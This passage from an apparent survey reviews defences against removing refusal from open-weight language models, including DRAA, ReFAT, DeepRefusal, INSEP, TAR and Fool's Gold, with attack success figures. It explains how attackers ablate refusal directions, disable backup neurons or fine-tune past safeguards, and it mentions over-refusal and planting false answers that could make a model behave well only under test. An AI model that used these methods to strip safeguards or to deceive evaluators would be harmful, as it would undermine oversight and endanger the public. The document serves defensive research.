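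DRAA did little to protect LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that reads images. After neurons were disabled, the model gave 187 harmful answers with DRAA and 228 without it on one set of image prompts, and 237 with it and 243 without it on another.

Removing the refusal direction is a more serious problem. This attack produced 299 harmful answers from the undefended Qwen2.5-7B and 291 from the version with DRAA, so the backup route barely helped. DRAA did better on Llama-3.2-3B, where it reduced the count from 133 to 37, although ordinary safety training alone reduced it to 55. DRAA probably failed on Qwen because all MLP neurons write to the same residual stream. If the backup neurons write refusal in much the same direction as the original ones, removing that direction disables both routes. Cho and colleagues warned about this kind of redundancy without diversity.

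### Why "dynamic" doesn't mean movement

Li and colleagues use "dynamic routing" to mean that refusal can rely on other neurons when some are missing. DRAA has no component that chooses a route when a request arrives. In computer security terms, this is redundancy rather than a moving target, because both routes are fixed in the released weights and an attacker can study the backup for as long as the original.

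A persistent attacker could disable the first route, then look for the second and disable that too. Li and colleagues let an attacker search again after each of two rounds, and the search picked different neurons each time. They take this as evidence that the model keeps redistributing refusal. But the search can't pick a neuron that is already off, so it would pick different neurons even if the model had stopped refusing. Li and colleagues give no attack success rates for these rounds.

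The closest measurement comes from a different experiment, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. Li and colleagues disabled one fixed set of neurons in both the defended and undefended versions, then also disabled the neurons whose activity had jumped in response. Harmful answers from the defended model rose from 81 to 169 out of 313, or from 26 to 54%. Those from the undefended model rose from 209 to 253. The backup neurons therefore contribute to refusal, as Li and colleagues conclude, but disabling them removes much of the protection that DRAA had added. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee against unlimited rounds of this kind of attack.

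### Learning to refuse without the signal

Three other defences simulate the loss of the refusal direction itself. The oldest is ReFAT. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) studied four prompt-based attacks and found that all of them weakened the refusal signal. Restoring the signal to its usual strength mostly stopped the attacks from working. Removing the signal during training could therefore simulate many different attacks, using a fraction of the computing needed to generate them.

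ReFAT repeatedly measures the refusal direction during training, removes it whenever the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It removes the direction by setting the signal along it to its typical value for harmless prompts, because setting it to zero noticeably damaged the model in early tests.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, apply a similar idea to Llama-3.1-8B protected by either of two defenses against fine-tuning. TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning, and SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. Removing the refusal direction succeeded on 26 to 62% of harmful requests with TAR and 73 to 96% with SEAM, depending on the test set. These figures somewhat favor the attacker, since a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions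 of the model answered it.

Kuo and colleagues' remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates refusal removal during training. It can supplement a defence such as TAR or SEAM, and they report that it lowers attack success by 10 to 20%. This modest gain still leaves many attacks successful.

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, uses randomness. It measures one refusal direction r before training and then removes it at random places inside the model:

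new activation = x − Q × M × (r·x) r

Here x is the activation at one layer and one position in the text. Q is randomly set to 0 or 1 for each layer, and M is randomly set to 0 or 1 for each position within a layer. If 0 and 1 are equally likely for both, the signal disappears at about a quarter of the combinations of layer and position, and the affected combinations keep changing. DeepRefusal also starts some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and teaches the model to switch to a refusal.

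The results differ between models. The table gives attack success rates for an attacker who uses the direction from the original model and for one who measures it again on the defended model.

| Model | No defence | DeepRefusal, original direction | DeepRefusal, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |

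On Llama-2-7B, training seems to have partly moved the signal, as a rotation would. Attacks using the old direction no longer worked at all, but measuring the direction again restored much of the attack's effect. On the other two models, neither the old direction nor the new one helped the attacker much, which is the result a real backup should produce.

The random removal ends when training ends, so it doesn't make refusal a moving target. It also isn't what stops the attacker. Xie and colleagues varied the probability of removal on Llama-3-8B while an attacker remeasured the direction.

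| Chance that each of Q and M is 1 | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

In the last row, the signal is missing everywhere, with no randomness left. The protection is complete, but the model refuses half of a set of harmless requests chosen to look alarming. Randomness mainly limits this over-refusal by letting the model train enough with the signal intact. The sudden change between 0.3 and 0.5 also suggests that a developer couldn't safely use the same setting on another model without testing it.

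When Xie and colleagues remeasured the refusal direction during training, much as ReFAT does, attack success on Llama-3-8B rose to 75.8%. They found that directions measured this way were unstable and often didn't control refusal. Even with the best version, Llama-3-8B's conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

### Refusals that take longer to say

Changing what the model writes when it refuses can also spread out the refusal signal. Most models refuse in a short, formulaic sentence at the start of the reply. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this pattern concentrates the signal and makes it easy to isolate. They trained three models on 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical reason, along with 5,711 ordinary answers.

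After the attacker measured and removed the refusal direction in each model, the models with extended refusals still refused 91 to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14 to 21% for the originals. The attack also did more damage. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 5 points on MMLU, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, nearly doubled from 26.7 to 49.5.

It is less clear why the method works. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that after the attack, the defended models keep more of their original separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-2-7B, though, the absolute distance was smaller in the defended version (61) than in the original (83). The defended version still refused 93% of requests and the original only 21%, so distance alone can't explain the difference in refusals.

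The format also has practical drawbacks, since the model begins to discuss a harmful topic before it refuses and users have to read more. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Brugere and colleagues note that the defence has been tested only against the standard way of measuring the signal.

### Shrinking the difference that attackers measure

All of these methods leave harmful and harmless requests clearly different along the direction that an attacker would measure. INSEP (Brugere et al., November 2026) trains the model to remove that difference. It projects each activation onto the attacker's direction, which gives one number per prompt, and then lowers a separability ratio like the one in Bait-and-Recover. This ratio is the squared gap between the harmful and harmless averages, divided by the sum of the two groups' variances.

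In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the two groups' averages were 2.13 apart before training, and the typical spread within a group was 0.39. If both groups have that spread, the ratio is about 15. After 150 training steps, the gap had shrunk to 0.09 and the spread had grown to 1.33, which gives a ratio of about 0.002.

Shrinking every activation wouldn't lower this ratio, because its numerator and denominator would shrink together. INSEP also remeasures the direction at every step, so the model can't simply move the signal elsewhere. By default, each step works on the layer where the two groups are easiest to tell apart.

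Random prompts might miss the requests that still stand out, so INSEP selects the prompts that are easiest to separate. At each step it draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread. It then picks the 64 prompts of each kind that are most separable along that axis. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from 128, but Brugere and colleagues show that the best 64 are always consecutive when the prompts are sorted along the axis. Each group has only 65 such runs, so INSEP checks only 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of runs.

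Separability would be easy to eliminate by making the model forget the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but then it would no longer refuse. Three more losses keep its behaviour in place:

total loss = 4 × (separability ÷ its starting value) + 4R + 2C + 2P

R rises if the model stops giving its original refusals to harmful prompts, and C rises if it stops giving its original answers to harmless ones. P rises if the model fails to refuse when its reply already begins with an agreement such as "Certainly". INSEP leaves out the original model's mistakes, so it doesn't train the model to repeat them.

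Brugere and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The harm figures are for an attacker who removes the refusal direction in the standard way.

| Version | Harm after attack | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.80 | 99% |
| No separability loss | 0.38 | 99.6% |
| No loss for agreeing openings (P) | 0.27 | 99.6% |
| No refusal loss (R) | 0.26 | 99.1% |
| Random prompts and layers | 0.11 | 99.3% |
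| Full INSEP | 0.05 | 100% |
| No harmless-answer loss (C) | 0.03 | 58.7% |

More than half of the reduction in harm remains without the separability loss, so much of INSEP's protection against this attack comes from training the model to refuse. Reducing separability still makes a clear difference. The elaborate choice of prompts and layers matters less. The overall score was 0.878 with it and 0.856 without it, and scores varied by about 0.01 between training runs. C is necessary because, as the last row shows, the version with the least harm also produced the most broken text.

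### What attackers can still measure

INSEP hides the difference between harmful and harmless prompts from only one kind of measurement. Brugere and colleagues tested several measurements on new prompts with Llama-3.2-1B. They scored each by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC of the attacker's usual direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488. But another direction, which accounts for the spread of the activations, still scored 0.999, and non-linear classifiers also separated the two groups almost perfectly. Training for six times as long made little difference to these results.

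The defence may still work, because telling harmful requests apart is different from finding what makes the model refuse them. When Brugere and colleagues removed the direction that scored 0.999, harm was only 0.036, about the same as with the usual direction. That direction already separated the prompts in the undefended model's first layer, before any decision about refusal, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about. Any model that can read requests will keep some trace of their subject, which no defence could remove without harming comprehension.

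INSEP trains on activations at the final token of the prompt, which leaves other positions less protected. On Llama-3.2-1B, attackers who could choose among the last five positions reached a harm score of 0.33, compared with 0.80 on the undefended model. A version of INSEP that covers all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but needed 500 training steps instead of 150. Attacks that remove many local directions were also slightly more effective than those that remove one, as expected, since INSEP targets one direction at a time.

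Brugere and colleagues name two stronger attackers that they didn't test. One searches the defended model for whatever direction best controls refusal, instead of comparing averages. Wollschläger and colleagues have already used this kind of search to find their cones of refusal directions. The other attacker locates refusal with a non-linear measurement. Brugere and colleagues know of no attack that does this and permanently alters the model, but they expect one to appear. They claim only that INSEP makes attacks based on estimating a direction harder.

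### No secret to find

DRAA and INSEP would work the same way even if the attacker knew every detail of them, including the random numbers used in training. This is an advantage over moving the signal, which stops helping once the attacker measures it again. On Llama-3.2-1B with INSEP, an attacker who measured again using prompts from a collection not used in training reached a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the same attack on the undefended model.

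A developer can therefore give everyone the same file and has no key to protect. The protection depends on how many ways the model has of refusing and whether one change can disable them all. Both are hard to determine in advance. DRAA's two routes looked separate when Li and colleagues disabled neurons, but turned out to be nearly the same when they removed a direction from Qwen2.5-7B.

As with the other defences, an attacker can still use a clean twin or fine-tune the model. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP, about the same as with no defence.

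## What attackers pay when defences are tested side by side

Most published results on refusal removal can't be compared, because each group chose its own models, attacks and measures. Brugere and colleagues looked at how eight earlier defences were first tested, and found that no paper had tried more than one way of editing refusal out of the weights. Their own comparison, the largest so far, tests INSEP and six other defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

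### Seven defences on eight models

Four of the rivals are AMRA, ReFAT, ART and Circuit Breakers. The other two are LAT, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, and Booster, which aims to resist harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues trained every defence afresh on every model with three random seeds. They also ran three of the attacks with three seeds each, so that one lucky run would not make a defence look weak. This gave nine measurements for each of those three attacks and three for each of the other two, or 33 for each defence on each model.

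They combined the results into the score described earlier, which in short form is

score = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU accuracy kept

On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm averaged 0.075 over the five attacks. Its lowest behaviour figure was 0.936, because it refused 6.4% of harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy did not fall. The score was therefore

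(1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87

Counting only the strongest attack, which scored 0.171 for harm on this model, lowers the score to

(1 − 0.171) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.78

The table gives both versions of the score, averaged over the models. AMRA's figures leave out Phi-4.

| Defence | Score with average harm | Score with worst harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 43% |
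| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 28% |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 58% |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 53% |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.170 | 64% |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 41% |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 14% |

INSEP loses 7% when the attacker can choose the attack, compared with an average of 36% across the table. LAT held harm to 0.003 against the attack that controls the start of the reply, but Heretic reached 0.506. Letting the attacker choose therefore drops LAT from fourth place to last among the defences. AMRA's small loss is less impressive than it looks, because its low scores come mainly from broken text, which reduces harm equally under every attack.

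Each defence compared with INSEP scored below the undefended version on at least one of the eight models, even when the score used average harm, and ReFAT did so on five. Booster's worst result was on Mistral-7B, where only about 10% of replies were coherent. INSEP had weaknesses too. Harm on Mistral-7B ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 depending on the attack, and the defended Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless requests.

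Heretic was the strongest attack on all eight undefended models, with an average harm of 0.82, but it took 4 to 21 times as long as simple removal. If simple removal costs $5, the figure Arditi and colleagues gave for a 70-billion-weight model, Heretic would cost $20 to $105.

### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP and also chose the attacks and the score. One of the five attacks controls how a reply begins, which INSEP trains against directly. When they left that attack out to check whether it explained the result, INSEP's average score fell only to 0.789, and the best rival, ART, scored 0.540.

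Tuning accounts for more of INSEP's lead. The main comparison used each rival's published settings, which other researchers had chosen for other models. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings per defence on Qwen2.5-7B, the best score for Circuit Breakers was 0.763, up from 0.459, and the best for ART was 0.730, up from 0.607. INSEP scored 0.864 with its default settings, so its margin over the best rival shrank from about 0.26 to 0.10. The rivals' tuned scores are probably too high, since each is the best of many tries with a single seed. In INSEP's own search, they also found a version that scored 0.949.

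ReFAT's average harm after attack was 0.586, higher than the 0.499 for undefended models. This is odd because ReFAT had been one of the harder defences to beat in the tests by Muhamed and colleagues. Brugere and colleagues may have trained a version that didn't match the original well, but their search for better settings raised its score only to 0.398.

The comparison also leaves out several defences, including DDO, Bait-and-Recover, DeepRefusal and the longer refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues. Brugere and colleagues have not released their defended models, so checking the ranking requires retraining them. INSEP is probably the best of the seven against these five attacks, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

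### Further training removes most of the difference

None of the five attacks trains the model further. In the separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning left the seven defences performing almost the same as no defence, and four of them, including Booster, did slightly worse. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main comparison, partly because it "fails to differentiate defenses".

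That is a reasonable way to rank defences against one family of attacks, but an attacker has no reason to respect the boundary. If fine-tuning counted as a sixth attack, INSEP's worst-case score on that model would fall from 0.78 to

(1 − 0.717) × 0.913 ≈ 0.26

where 0.717 is the harm after fine-tuning. The undefended model scores 0.16.

Larger tests have produced similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because an attacker who wrecks the model gains little. Without that rule, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful was one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from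 59% to 18%.

Even with the rule, the strongest attack reached a harm score above 0.74 on every model. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on 64 examples. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93, so their size did not protect them.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had defended and released, including ReFAT, Circuit Breakers and LAT. Of these five, only TAR, which is designed to resist fine-tuning, clearly lowered the worst result, by 0.12. Even before any attack, the TAR model was much less capable than the original, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45%, so it would be less useful to attackers and to everyone else.

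Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would score on ten-option questions. Harm scores still averaged at least 0.70 after malicious attacks. Most of the other defences barely changed the chat models' abilities or their vulnerability.

Some defences did help against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and to data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With carefully tuned settings, Booster lowered harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Full-strength fine-tuning raised harm to at least 0.82 on every one of these models. Such defences might be useful to a host that sells fine-tuning and screens its customers' data. They could also protect people who weaken refusal by accident,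 since Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised harm too. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights can train for more steps and use a larger share of harmful examples.

### Why claims of thousands of steps did not hold

The TAR paper reported that its defence could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The paper on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise, reported resistance to 10,000 harmful examples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences by repeating the original attacks with different random seeds.

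Qi and colleagues tested TAR on hazardous knowledge rather than refusal. The defended model scored about 25% on a four-option exam, the same as guessing. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, for 1,000 steps a run. For each attack, the best of the five runs raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The published results were within the range they saw, so the original researchers had reported real runs that happened to go well for the defence.

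Retrying in this way takes an attacker at most five times as much compute. If each run had a 40% chance of working, for instance, at least one of five would succeed about 92% of the time. RepNoise had the same weakness at two of the three learning rates tested. It also lost much of its effect after the model was trained on only 100 harmless examples, which suggests that RepNoise had never removed the harmful material from the model.

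The average result that TAR's developers reported hid some of this. It covered 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with one dataset. An average over many similar attacks can look good even when one of them works, and the original paper's results included one that largely worked.

Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, far beyond the several hundred steps seen in outside tests. Many methods fail much sooner. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that 16 fine-tuning steps were enough to undo leading methods for removing harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that methods that last longer usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

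Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data has done better. Casper and colleagues cite models that resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps because they had never learned the subject. Filtering seems to work for keeping whole scientific fields out of a model, but much less well for shaping simpler tendencies, such as whether the model refuses. It limits what an attacker gains by removing refusal, but doesn't make refusal harder to remove.

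Steps are also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, since thousands of them can take little compute. Counting them also reveals little about how quickly a defence weakens, which *TamperTest* (2026) tries to capture by measuring the model throughout fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may not be the easiest route either. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with much less effort, without changing the weights.

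### Letting refusal go and spoiling the answers

Fool's Gold, which Russinovich published in August 2026, makes hazardous answers unreliable instead of protecting refusal. The attacker can get an answer with almost no effort, but finding out whether it is right takes work.

Training switches between the model as released and a simulated version with refusal removed. The simulation measures the refusal direction again every 100 steps, as an attacker would. Over the first 300 steps, training lowers the loss

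loss = decoy loss + refusal loss + 2 × drift loss

The decoy loss falls as the simulated version becomes more likely to give prepared wrong answers. Each wrong answer is one of the model's own answers with one essential detail changed. The refusal loss keeps the released version refusing as before, and the drift loss keeps its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The first stage is not enough, because the model can still produce the right answers and often does. In the second stage, Russinovich removes refusal from the current version of the model, collects 16 answers to each training request and has an automated judge sort them into flawed and usable. DPO, the training method that DRAA also uses, then makes the flawed answers more likely than the usable ones. The process repeats for several rounds and stops if the model becomes too unreliable on harmless requests.

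Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to check that training can tie a behaviour to the removal of refusal. On Qwen3-14B, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before removal and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training on the same phrase, the rate fell from 78% to 0.14% after removal.

The main test measured how many hazardous answers had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. GPT-4.1 judged this by checking three to seven essential details in each answer. Seven of the eight models passed Russinovich's criteria, with fatal flaws in 51 to 90% of answers after refusal was removed. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, had fatal flaws in only 20% of answers, compared with 14% for its undefended version.

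The last column of the table gives the share of requests for which someone could assemble a fully correct procedure from 64 answers. A dash means the test did not work even on the undefended model.

| Model | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, Fool's Gold | Recovered from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | – |
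| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

The 8.3% for Qwen3-14B is 2 requests out of 24, so the true rate could easily be twice as high, but the same method recovered 18 of the 24 from the undefended model. The defence did much worse on Qwen3.5-27B. The correct answers recurred among varied wrong ones, so combining many answers revealed them. Russinovich treats the result for the 122-billion-weight model as exploratory because human checkers disagreed with the reference answers.

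An attacker also has to know which assembled procedures to trust. In a larger test on Qwen3-14B, with 74 requests, an attacker who kept only the clearest results accepted 15, and 10 of those contained a false detail. On the undefended model, 98% of accepted results were correct. On Qwen3.5-27B, the attacker accepted 13 of 24 results and all 13 were correct, so Fool's Gold gives little protection there against anyone willing to generate 64 answers.

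### What outside knowledge is worth

Fool's Gold hinders attackers mainly by making it hard to tell which details are correct. If an attacker could check every detail perfectly, the share of requests that yield a complete procedure on Qwen3-14B would rise from 4.2% to 41.7%. It would not reach 100%, because for about a fifth of the essential details the model never gave the right value in 64 answers.

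Further training shows the same pattern. Rewarding the altered model for compliance left more than half of its answers fatally flawed, since a confident wrong answer looks as compliant as a right one. Training on harmless examples reduced the share of flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but it did so by replacing wrong answers with vague ones. The share of essential details that were correct stayed at about 16%, compared with 52% for the undefended model. When the training data included hazardous answers from another source, that share rose to 38%. An attacker with such a source can therefore undo much of the defence, but may have less need for the model.

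The headline figures may be too high. An expert in the field confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the automated judge had found, but also found flaws in about 40% of the answers the judge had passed. Stricter marking also raises the flaw rate for undefended models. When Russinovich adjusted for the expert's verdicts, the benefit of the defence fell to roughly half the automated estimate, though it remained positive on the models the expert checked.

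Fool's Gold also doesn't protect against attacks that leave the weights unchanged. When Russinovich used prompt wording to get past refusal on the defended Qwen3-14B, about 19% of answers had fatal flaws, almost the same as for the original model. This limitation is deliberate, because a defence that falsified answers in the released model could mislead ordinary users.

### The risks of planting false answers

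A procedure that fails can still hurt anyone nearby, whatever the intentions of the person following it. Russinovich had 448 answers audited for errors that might make a procedure more hazardous than the correct one. The rate was 6.9% for defended models, 1.3% for the errors that undefended models make by themselves, and 8.8% for the wrong answers prepared for training. Russinovich says safe use would need much stronger checks on the false answers than the study established.

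Training a model to give wrong answers once refusal is removed may mislead people who aren't attackers, such as someone who downloads a modified copy because the original refused legitimate questions. The errors also spread beyond the topics used in training, to other harmful requests that involve a procedure. The effect on harmless questions was smaller. Across seven models, accuracy on ordinary laboratory protocols fell by an average of about 3 points after refusal was removed, but on gpt-oss-20b it fell by nearly 10.

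Russinovich recommends including a notice with the model to warn users about altered copies. This seems a minimum precaution, but anyone who shares an altered copy can leave the notice out. A notice also alerts attackers that they need to check the answers they get. This does limited harm, because the defence is already designed for attackers who know about it, and knowing that many answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones.

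A dishonest developer could also use the training method to make a model behave well in tests but mislead people under some other condition. Casper and colleagues warn that methods for planting false beliefs in a model generalise poorly and can disturb related knowledge. No developer has released a model protected by Fool's Gold.

### The bill for each defence

The table sets out what each defence for open-weight models adds to the attacker's costs. A public clean twin removes every cost in it.

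| Defence | Attacker cost raised | Measured size | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the refusal signal | One new measurement | About 30 seconds on one GPU | Attack success stays close to the undefended rate |
| AMRA | Quality of the altered model | Average score of 0.378, below the 0.469 for no defence | Often breaks the model for ordinary users too |
| DDO | Repeated measurement and some quality | 15 to 20 minutes for eight rounds | Success climbs back to 65%, from 73% with no defence |
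| Bait-and-Recover | Adapting a public tool | Refusal after attack of 72%, up from 16% | Untested against an attacker who adapts |
| DRAA | Disabling backup neurons | 26 harmful answers out of 313, down from 279 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 291 harmful answers when the attacker removes the refusal direction |
| INSEP | Finding an attack that works | Worst-case score of 0.741, up from 0.170 | 100 steps of fine-tuning on a small model |
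| TAR | Fine-tuning runs and quality | 5,000 steps claimed; repeated runs of 1,000 succeeded | Large loss of ability before any attack |
| Fool's Gold | Checking the answers | Fatal flaws in 51 to 90% of answers on seven models | Outside information, or many answers on some models |

The measured increases in attackers' time and computing are small. The loss of quality is larger, but with AMRA and TAR it also affects the developer's own users. Fool's Gold is the only defence that requires something from the attacker that a GPU can't supply, and it also poses the most serious risks to other people.

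Several other demands on attackers could matter more, but no study appears to have measured them. The most obvious is skilled labour. Researchers report how long an attack runs, but not how many hours an expert needs to understand a new defence and adapt to it, or how often a less skilled person gives up. No defence for an open model has a rating like the ones safe makers have used for years. As Qi and colleagues point out, a safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

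Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data is a real obstacle. For Fool's Gold, Russinovich counts how many details an attacker would have to verify, but doesn't estimate how much money, time or danger each check would involve. It is also unclear how the resources an attack needs grow with model size. Most of these tests used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions or even trillions. Just running one of those takes expensive hardware.

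Even a good estimate of expert hours would apply only to the first attacker, because everyone else can download the altered model. Fool's Gold is a partial exception, since each new user of an altered copy still gets wrong answers and has to check for them.
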